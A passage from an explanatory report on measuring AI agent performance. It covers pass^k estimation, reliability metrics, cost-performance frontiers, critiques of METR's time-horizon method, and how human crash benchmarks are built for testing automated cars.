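| 9 | 20% | 43.0% | 26.8% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 16.8% | 30.2% |
| 7 | 0% | 5.8% | 20.1% |
| 6 or fewer | 0% | 1.7% or less | 12.1% |

The true pass^8 here is 16.8%, and the unbiased estimates average to that. But more than 60% of individual evaluations will give an estimate of 2.2% or less, and about one in nine will give 100%. The standard deviation of the estimates is 30 percentage points.

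The estimate is so unstable because the groups overlap. Any two groups of eight from the same ten runs share at least six runs, so the 45 groups contain little more information than one group. A single failure appears in 36 of them, so it cuts the estimate from 100% to 20%. With 40 runs, Milletarì and Kundu's variance formula gives a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

The simpler estimate, (c/n)ᵏ, is nearly as unstable and is too high on average. In this example it averages 28.7%, because a lucky set of runs raises it by more than an unlucky set lowers it. Li and colleagues use it for Thinkingbox because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, which makes it hard to distinguish between weak agents. For a suite's overall score, however, the unbiased estimator is usually the better choice. Averaging over 500 such tasks would reduce its standard deviation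 to about 1.3 points, but would not reduce the simpler estimate's 12-point bias.

Both formulas assume that attempts are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) warns that repeated runs can share hidden conditions, such as a prompt template or cache state. If a website the task needs is down for an afternoon, ten runs that afternoon will all fail for the same reason. Spreading the runs over several days would reduce this problem.

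### What an average can hide

An evaluator should calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results, because applying the formula to the average success rate can give a very different answer. METR reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

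If the success rate is 50% on the mixed tasks, it is also 50% overall. Applying the formula to that average gives a pass^8 of 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. Calculating it task by task gives:

pass^8 = (1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0) + (1/3 × 0.5⁸) ≈ 33%

pass@8 is likewise about 67%, compared with the 99.6% that a uniform success rate of 50% would imply. Retrying helps only with the mixed third.

The 0.4% figure is the chance that the agent completes eight different tasks picked at random from a large pool like this one, whereas 33% is the chance that it completes the same randomly picked task eight times in a row. A high pass^k is therefore not the chance that a firm handling many different requests will have a day without errors.

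The 33% is also probably too high, because "every time" covers only a handful of runs. METR now runs each task six times, and an agent with a true success rate of 90% on a task would have a 53% chance of passing all six runs.

Thinkingbox shows how much agents with similar average scores can differ in reliability. Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on each of the 507 tasks. Their published pass^20 figures seem to mix the two estimators, so the table gives the share of tasks solved in all 20 runs, which equals the unbiased estimate when k = n.

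| Model | Average success rate | Solved in all 20 runs | Mixed results | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 31.6% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 65.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 25.4% | 29.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 80.5% | 6.1% |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same average score, but Opus 5 succeeded on every attempt for almost twice as many tasks. Kimi K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but only 13% on every attempt. It would be a good choice if a reliable checker could select from its attempts, but a poor one for serving customers directly.

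Some of the inconsistency may come from the test, because a language model plays the customer in Thinkingbox and its wording changes between runs. An automatic audit flagged unsupported claims in 10.4% of the simulated customer's follow-up messages to GPT-5.4, compared with 1.7% of those to Opus 5. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of flags from all models, so these unsupported claims probably explain little of the gap.

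Repeated runs can also show whether a new version solves more tasks or solves the same tasks more reliably. Milletarì and Kundu compared a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, before and after further training on Thinkingbox's outcome rewards. The average success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, but pass@5 and pass@20 did not change significantly. Training seems mostly to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes. In the banking scenario, the average rose by 14.5 points, yet the observed success rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of those falls are surely noise, but a firm that depends on one of those tasks would want to check whether the model had become worse at it.

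To test whether one configuration is more reliable than another, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) records whether each configuration solved each task in every run. It applies McNemar's test to these results, which uses only the tasks where the two configurations differ. It also uses a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare the number of successes on each task. This test can detect an improvement from one success in three runs to two, which McNemar's test would miss.

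### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Repeated runs of an identical task won't reveal every way an agent can be unreliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics in four groups, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. The table gives the main formula for each group, where p is the observed success rate on a task.

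| Group | What it covers | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether results, actions and costs stay the same between runs | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)² |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with tool faults, changed data formats and rephrased instructions | Accuracy under the change / normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)² |
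| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how seriously | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of violations) |

The consistency formula gives 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0 if it succeeds in exactly half. The full consistency score also includes how similar the agent's actions are and how much its use of time and money varies. The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

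Rabanser and colleagues score safety separately because a rare disaster would hardly change the overall average. Their severity weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high. An agent with low-severity violations on 4% of tasks therefore gets the same safety score, 0.99, as an agent with high-severity violations on 1% of tasks. The evaluator should also report the number of violations at each severity level so that readers can see this difference.

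The experiment covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They attempted the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks left after the researchers excluded 24 with known errors. Each agent ran every task five times under normal conditions. For the robustness tests, the researchers used five rephrased versions of each instruction, simulated faults such as timeouts, and changed the tools' data formats, such as turning "14:00" into "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o judged rule violations from the transcripts.

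Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Recent models were better calibrated, meaning their average confidence was closer to their actual success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which answers were wrong. Rephrasing an instruction lowered some models' performance much more than others', while most models handled tool faults well.

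The result on tool faults is weaker evidence than it looks. The software introduced a fault in 20% of tool calls, but the published pseudocode then retries each failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. At those rates, only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent.

Overall reliability scores also aren't comparable with accuracy scores, because an agent that fails nearly every task can still score well on consistency. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The least accurate agent had an outcome consistency of 0.80, compared with 0.55 for one that succeeded about half the time.

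Across the 15 agents, reliability and accuracy have a correlation of about 0.92. Much of this correlation comes from predictability, which ranges from 0.43 to 0.84, while consistency ranges only from 0.69 to 0.84. An agent that always claims 90% confidence would score 0.35 on predictability if it were right 20% of the time and 0.83 if it were right 80% of the time, even though its confidence would be no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The separate metrics, such as consistency between runs and the ability to identify wrong answers, are better evidence that reliability lags.

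The number of runs also affects outcome consistency scores. With five runs, a task that the agent has a 50% chance of completing scores 0.2 on average instead of 0. Evaluators should therefore compare scores only when they come from the same number of runs. Scores from early versions of the paper aren't comparable either, because a faulty formula gave zero to every task with mixed results.

### Time, money, human help and severe errors

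The simplest useful measure of cost is the total spent divided by the number of tasks solved, since failed attempts cost money too. Running Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench cost about twice as much in total with CORE-Agent as with Claude Code, but 3.6 times as much per solved task. Prices change, so it is sensible to record tokens, tool calls and retries, as Milletarì and Kundu suggest. Costs can also vary a lot between runs, so a firm setting a budget needs to know a high percentile of the cost as well as the average.

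Time is harder to compare. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, but it doesn't publish exact times because they depend so much on the company serving the model and on the setup. An evaluator who reports time should name the company, describe the setup, and include the time people spend checking the agent's work.

Evaluations need to count handovers to people separately from successes and errors. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that an agent that recognises it can't support a conclusion and passes the case to a person has behaved reliably. A plain success rate counts this as a failure. Suppose agent A completes 80 of 100 tasks and gets 20 wrong without warning anyone. Agent B completes 70, hands over 25 and gets 5 wrong without warning. If a handover costs $10 and an unnoticed error costs $100,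 A's errors cost $2,000, while B's handovers and errors cost $750 in total.

The evaluator should report completed, handed-over and wrong tasks separately. If handovers counted as successes, an agent that handed over every task would get a perfect score. Other tasks require the user to act, for example by changing a setting on a phone that the agent can't access. For these, Agarwal and colleagues track whether the agent's instructions were clear, how long the user took, and whether the handoff succeeded.

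Agents with almost the same success rate can differ in how severe their failures are. In Thinkingbox, Li and colleagues sorted failed runs by their main fault. An incorrect change to the company's records was the main fault in 2.0% of Opus 5's failures and 8.3% of GPT-5.4's, or about 0.7% and 2.9% of all attempts. Most other failures involved tool errors that the agent didn't recover from, and these may be easier to notice. When severe errors are very rare, a few hundred attempts aren't enough to establish their rate, a problem that also arises in testing automated cars.

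### One score, a profile or a frontier

When readers will value cost and success differently, a cost-performance frontier is more useful than a ranking. An agent is on the frontier if no other agent is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Consider four agents, and suppose that whoever uses them has to pay to put each failure right:

| Agent | Cost per task | Success rate | Total cost per task if a failure costs $5 | Total cost per task if a failure costs $50 |
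|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.50 | 50% | $3.00 | $25.50 |
| B | $1.00 | 70% | $2.50 | $16.00 |
| C | $2.00 | 65% | $3.75 | $19.50 |
| D | $4.00 | 80% | $5.00 | $14.00 |

Agent C is not on the frontier, because B is both cheaper and better. The choice among the other three depends on what a failure costs. A is cheapest overall if a failure costs less than $2.50, B if it costs between $2.50 and $30, and D if it costs more. Publishing the frontier lets each reader make this calculation. The points should have error bars, since a few lucky runs can put an agent on the frontier.

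A profile, which lists several measures side by side, is better when good performance on one measure can't make up for bad performance on another. For example, using fewer tokens doesn't make up for deleting a customer database. A profile also helps when the agent's role is undecided. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures may be good enough for an assistant whose work a person reviews, but not for an agent that works on its own.

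There is still a good case for a single score. Anyone who chooses between agents is weighing the measures against each other, and a formula that combines them makes those weights visible. With a dozen measures, nearly every agent will lead on at least one, which its developer can advertise. A statistical test of whether one agent outperforms another or matches people also works best with a single main outcome that the evaluator chose in advance.

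The single score should have a meaning outside the evaluation. The total cost per task in the table above is in dollars, so a firm can compare it with what it pays now. An equal-weight average of consistency, robustness and predictability has no such unit, and it lets a gain of 0.05 in one offset a loss of 0.05 in another for no obvious reason.

A firm choosing an agent for a known job can reasonably set a maximum rate of severe errors, drop any agent that exceeds it, and rank the rest by total cost per task. The frontier and the profile are more useful for a public leaderboard, whose readers have many jobs in mind. In either case, publishing the result of every attempt lets readers calculate pass@k, pass^k or their own weighted score.

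## Using human completion time to measure difficulty

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the tasks, since an agent that solves 60% of one suite might solve only 20% of a harder one. METR's time horizon rates agents on a scale of how long tasks take a person, which has meaning outside the suite. METR's chart of horizons by release date has become one of the best-known pictures of AI progress, and critics spent much of 2026 arguing about what it measures.

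### From test runs to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues calculate an agent's horizon in four steps.

1. Give each task a length, usually the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. If there is no usable time, an expert estimates one.
2. Run the agent on each task several times and mark every run as a success or a failure.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
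4. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%. That length is the agent's 50% time horizon.

Many of the tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so the fit weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of nine tasks then counts three times as much as a single unrelated task, instead of nine times as much.

Because the curve uses the logarithm of length, it treats the step from 5 to 10 minutes as the same increase in difficulty as the step from 5 to 10 hours. The curve is logistic:

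p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 1/2. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate, as METR sets out in its March 2026 analysis:

horizon at success rate p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Take an agent with h = 4 hours and β = 0.8. For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25 to the power 1.25 is 0.177. Multiplying by 240 minutes gives an 80% horizon of about 42 minutes. Other success rates follow in the same way:

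| Success rate | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 20% | 22.6 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours |
| 80% | 42 minutes |
| 90% | 15 minutes |
| 95% | 6 minutes |
| 99% | 46 seconds |

The slope β strongly affects every row except the 50% one. The 80% horizon would be an hour with β = 1 and 24 minutes with β = 0.6. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

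### Why the 99% figure is extrapolation

The estimate that the agent in this example succeeds on 99% of 46-second tasks comes from extending a curve, not from observing that success rate. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, which are fitted to all the agent's runs together. Kwa points out in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) that, oddly, an agent that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon because the curve becomes shallower.

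A different curve through the same 50% point gives a very different 99% horizon. If the agent had a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, so that its success rate halved with every four hours of task length, its 99% horizon would be about 3.5 minutes, more than four times the logistic figure.

Choosing between these curves would take far more data. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon needs about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, which is more than METR's whole suite contained at the time. Even an agent that passed all 300 could have a true failure rate of up to about 1%. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would be zero. METR therefore reports horizons only at 50% and 80%.

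### What a four-hour horizon does not mean

A four-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a person four hours, not to how long an agent can work on its own. Work that splits into independent pieces doesn't count as one long task, however long it takes in total. METR, for example, treats 1,000 maths problems that each take a person an hour as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

An agent's time horizon varies with the type of task, so it doesn't measure the share of jobs the agent can do. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and come with clear instructions and automatic grading. When METR applied the method to visual computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on its software tasks. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. In *The Most Important Charts in AI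 are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that horizons for research work inside AI companies are also far shorter than METR's figures.

Human completion time may not predict a model's success at all on some kinds of work. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance coding jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should roughly follow the hours required, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why there was no correlation.

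In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a suite of long computer tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate fell as estimated human completion time rose, as expected. It fully completed 24% of the tasks that annotators estimated would take a person under 45 minutes, 5% of those between 137 and 163 minutes, and none of the 17 longest. Because its success rate was well below 50% even on the shortest group, any 50% horizon for this agent would be an extrapolation.

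Even within software, a firm can't necessarily hand over every task shorter than four hours to an agent with a four-hour horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly if mistakes are hard to spot. As the GPT-5 results showed, a 50% success rate can arise largely because the agent always completes some tasks and never completes others.

### Results from 2025 to late 2026

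Kwa and colleagues' first results covered models released from 2019 to early 2025. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes, about 3,300 times as long. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons doubled every 204 days. The horizon for o3 was above the long-run trend, a possible sign that progress had sped up.

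The researchers also read a random sample of failed runs. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, while OpenAI's later o1 did so in 2 of 32. o1 gave up too early in half of its failures, though the tasks it failed were also harder.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the horizons of several models:

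| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | +18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |

Measured progress between the same models changed when METR switched to a new task suite. GPT-5's time horizon was 16 times that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the old suite and 59 times on the new one. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

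METR also moved to new evaluation software, which had a smaller effect overall but could still matter for individual models. On the old tasks, when only the software changed, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and o3's fell from 94 to 78, though chance differences between runs account for some of this.

Models soon reached the limit of what the larger suite could reliably measure. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early March, Claude Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

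The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours and few that the best agents consistently fail. The method locates the 50% point by finding where an agent's failures become common, so if failures are rare even on the longest tasks, a handful of results can move that point by many hours.

METR then had to rely more on other evidence. In its 2026 predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR concluded that the model was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results. It based this judgment mainly on one task, a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic.

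Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, though models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

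### Curve choice and noisy task lengths

As fewer of the suite's tasks remained hard for the best agents, those agents' estimates came to depend more on the statistical method. In early March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR then tested how much other reasonable choices of method would change the results.

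A weakness of the logistic curve is that it is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the curve gives a 0.14% chance of failing a one-minute task when β = 1 and a 1.9% chance when β = 0.6. Even one such failure shifts the fit towards the shallower curve, which makes the failure about 14 times as likely. A shallower curve tends to raise the strongest agents' 50% horizons and lower their 80% horizons.

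METR demonstrated the effect by changing Opus 4.6's results so that every run on a task under 15 minutes counted as a success. The changed results are at least as good as the real ones on every task, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

A single person's completion time is often wrong by a factor of two or three, so the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose lengths are overestimated. An agent that completes these tasks gets credit for more human work than it did. METR estimated the size of this effect using simulation and extrapolation (SIMEX). It added random errors to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed as the errors grew, and extrapolated back to zero error.

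This correction cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%. METR considers the figure very rough because adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes had no effect on the horizon and sometimes more than doubled it. For models before Opus 4.5, noise made little difference to the 50% horizon.

The choice of tasks can matter just as much. About 15% of the suite is public, and removing those tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, while most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks that Opus 4.6 did very well on. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon estimate.

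| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| All runs on tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | About 9 h |
| One slope shared by all models | About 8 h 20 min |
| Standard method with the noise correction | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

Every figure is within the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as METR points out for most of the variations it tried. That is a fair defence of the interval but not of the headline number, because all the alternatives are lower. The version with a shared slope also made the best predictions for task families left out of the fit, which is a good reason to prefer it.

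Kwa gives practical reasons for keeping the simpler method. METR wanted a method that readers could easily understand, and the suite had too few tasks to support a more flexible curve. Calculating the confidence intervals also takes about 300,000 fits. These were good reasons in 2025, when the alternatives gave similar answers for the models then available, but they are weaker for an agent whose horizon can change by a third depending on the curve.

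### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human completion time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests this assumption with 228 METR tasks and 26 AI models. It uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of successes and failures. It then fits a flexible curve relating each task's difficulty to its human completion time.

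Difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

As an extreme case, suppose tasks that take humans 3 to 25 minutes are all equally hard for agents. Raising a model's success rate on them from 49% to 51% would then move its horizon from under 3 minutes to over 25. This may partly explain why the January revision changed the estimate for the November 2023 GPT-4 so much, since both the old and new values, 8.5 and 3.6 minutes, fall in this flat range.

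Nguyen and Fithian checked that the bend was not just a better fit to old data by predicting results on task families they had left out. Their two models did better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly those of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AI models, the methods gave nearly the same results, so the flat stretch is little help in deciding whether Opus 4.6's horizon should be 7 hours or 12.

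In METR's data, repeated runs add less information than the standard model assumes. If runs were independent, all of a model's runs on a task would have the same result about 60% of the time, but this happened 83% of the time. Running a task eight times is therefore a poor substitute for adding more tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian find that METR's published horizons match the ability scores from item-response theory almost perfectly once both are on the same scale (R² = 0.996). The scores match METR's horizons more closely than they match Nguyen and Fithian's own. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of relative ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong. This may not hold for longer tasks. Difficulty could flatten again at 50 hours, or rise sharply, and a straight-line model would not reveal it.

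### Adding the human failures

METR bases its task lengths on the times of people who succeeded, which makes difficult tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) recalculated the horizons to account for failed attempts and for uncertainty in the human times. Including the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and allowing for the uncertainty widened the intervals around them by 14%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

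The doubling time is so stable because it depends on ratios. If every task really takes people 40% longer than METR thinks, every horizon rises by 40% and the growth between models stays the same. The doubling time changes only if the error differs between short and long tasks. For example, suppose the true length is related to the measured one by a power law:

true length = a × (measured length)^γ

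If a task's true length equals a times its measured length raised to the power γ, then a has no effect on the doubling time of the time horizon, but the true doubling time is the measured one divided by γ. For example, if tasks that appear ten times as long are really only eight times as long, γ is 0.90 and the true doubling time is about 11% longer than the measured one.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of error can be large. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, using developers' estimates of task length, and got a doubling time of about 70 days. METR's own tasks gave 143 days for models from 2024. A likely reason for the difference is that the developers underestimated the easy tasks, which would exaggerate the gap in length between easy and hard tasks and make the doubling time look shorter.

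ErnestScribbler identifies a possible bias that can't be tested with the published data. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the measured times for those tasks are too short compared with those for easier tasks. Time horizons would then have grown faster than METR reports.

Kwa had answered part of this criticism in January. He agreed that counting failures would increase the estimated task lengths, but argued that an error that varied with task length couldn't matter much to the long-run trend, because task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the estimates for the longest tasks were off by a factor of two relative to the shortest, the doubling time would change by only about 8%.

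This reply works for the six-year trend but not for recent changes. Horizons rose from 121 minutes for o3 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, about 1.4 doublings. If the times for five-hour tasks were off by a factor of two relative to those for two-hour tasks, the true gain could be about 0.4 or 2.4 doublings. Kwa passes on a similar warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of the longest tasks have only estimated times.

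Some of these estimates are clearly doubtful. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data listed the easy version of one task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10 hours.

### What the curve leaves unknown about long tasks

The curve could be read as a record of how an agent's risk of failure changes while it works. Toby Ord, a philosopher, suggested in 2025 that agents might fail at a constant rate per minute of human work, which would give each agent a half-life. Later fits suggested that the rate falls as a task goes on, and Ord accepted this. If that reading is right, a falling rate would be good news for long projects, because an agent that had worked for a few hours without failing would be less likely to fail in the next hour.

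Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curve can't support that conclusion. Suppose that, at every task length, half the tasks have a failure half-life of one hour and the rest have a half-life of eight hours. Average success is then 71% on one-hour tasks and 25% on eight-hour tasks. If the hourly risk implied by the first figure applied throughout, success on eight-hour tasks would be only 6%. The risk seems to fall with time, even though it is constant on every task, because almost all the eight-hour successes come from tasks with the longer half-life.

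Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations, but only if the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption on two open models, using a task whose steps a program could check. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered average accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. To measure how an agent performs late in a long project, an evaluator should therefore save the agent's work at fixed points and grade each stage.

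The same mixing of easy and hard tasks affects the 80% horizon. Moss found in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that this horizon can differ by about a factor of ten depending on whether it refers to a task of typical difficulty for its length or one picked at random. A firm that can't tell in advance which tasks are unusually hard needs the figure for a random task.

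### Which claims survive

The claim that horizons have grown exponentially has held up best against criticism. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute it, and ErnestScribbler's corrections barely change the growth rate. But *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the horizons of the best models of 2025 fell. Because the topics of these tasks were public, a developer could improve its model's horizon by training on similar material, perhaps unintentionally. A reader replied that the trend also rests on six years of earlier models and on other benchmarks. The critic who wrote *Against the METR Graph* answered, in a discussion at Transformer, that those benchmarks have the same faults, including guessed task times and heavy training on them by AI companies.

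That weakens the support from other benchmarks, but such faults seem unlikely to explain most of a rise from two seconds to many hours. They could easily change how fast the rise appears in a single year. METR's own doubling-time estimates range from 89 days, for the period since 2024 on the revised suite, to 207 days, for 2019 to 2025. Anyone who quotes a doubling time should include the period and the suite.

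*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that a steadily falling error rate is enough to produce exponential growth in horizons, so each doubling needn't reflect a dramatic improvement in agents. It models a task as a series of steps that must all succeed, each of which fails with a small probability ε. The longest task an agent can complete half the time then has about 0.69/ε steps. An agent with a 1% error rate manages 69 steps, and halving the error rate to 0.5% doubles that to 138. The model doesn't account for mistakes that agents correct.

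Forecasts are much less certain than the record of past growth. Moss fitted four growth curves that matched METR's data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Kwa and colleagues originally extrapolated that AI agents would reach a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They would reach it sooner at the faster rates measured since then, if those rates last and the tasks remain comparable.

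Model rankings hold when the gaps between models are large. All seven models in the January table kept their order when METR changed the suite, although about two-thirds of the new suite's tasks came from the old one, some in revised form. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's curve with an exponential one on a set of mathematical programming problems, and the two produced closely matching rankings. The same tasks also tend to be hard for different models, so errors in the task set push their horizons in the same direction. This makes a comparison between two models more precise than their separate intervals suggest. Even so, Kwa sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

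The absolute length of the horizon is the weakest of the three. For models with horizons in the middle of the suite's range, METR's intervals usually extend about a factor of two in each direction. These intervals include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, but not from the choice of people, the treatment of failures or the choice of curve. When Opus 4.5's official horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. For an agent with a horizon near the top of the suite's range, a lower limit such as "at least five hours for a contractor new to the code" is easier to defend than a single number.

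## What can be borrowed from testing automated cars

Success rates and time horizons describe how much an agent can do. A firm that lets an agent issue refunds or edit a live database also needs to know how often the agent will do serious damage, and whether human staff do so less often. Researchers who test automated cars have faced similar questions for more than a decade. The cars rarely fail, human drivers fail too, and other road users react to what the car does. Many of the researchers' methods also work for language agents, but some rely on things that office work lacks.

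### How to build a human crash benchmark

A crash benchmark is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven. The hard part is finding a human rate that covers the same kind of driving and the same kind of crash as the automated fleet's. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, used police crash records and government mileage estimates to derive such a rate for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company.

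Crash rates vary widely by place. In the benchmark Kusano and colleagues used, human drivers in San Francisco had 5.82 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.76 nationally. Compared with the national rate, a fleet exactly as safe as San Francisco's human drivers would look more than three times as dangerous. Their benchmark used records from the counties where Waymo operates and included only passenger vehicles on surface streets, because Waymo's driverless service did not use freeways. Waymo now also weights each part of a city by how much its cars drive there. It can't adjust for time of day because the public mileage figures are annual averages.

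Comparisons between automated cars and human drivers also have to count the same kinds of crashes for both. Until June 2025, US rules required operators of automated cars to report contacts that did any damage, while police records mostly leave out minor bumps. In about half of the Waymo collisions that Kusano and colleagues examined, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. Comparing all of Waymo's reported collisions with police records would be unfair to Waymo, so most comparisons use only crashes with a police report, an injury or an inflated airbag.

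People also fail to report many crashes that belong in the records. The US road safety regulator estimates that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, which gives a simple correction:

true number = reported number / (1 − 0.32) ≈ 1.47 × reported number

This correction raises the human crash rate and so favours the automated car. Without it, Waymo's latest estimate of its reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on it. The uncertainty is far greater for minor damage. Corrected police records give 10.5 damaged vehicles per million miles in San Francisco, while sensors fitted to human-driven ride-hail cars there gave 64.9. Kusano and colleagues call their comparison of minor crashes inconclusive.

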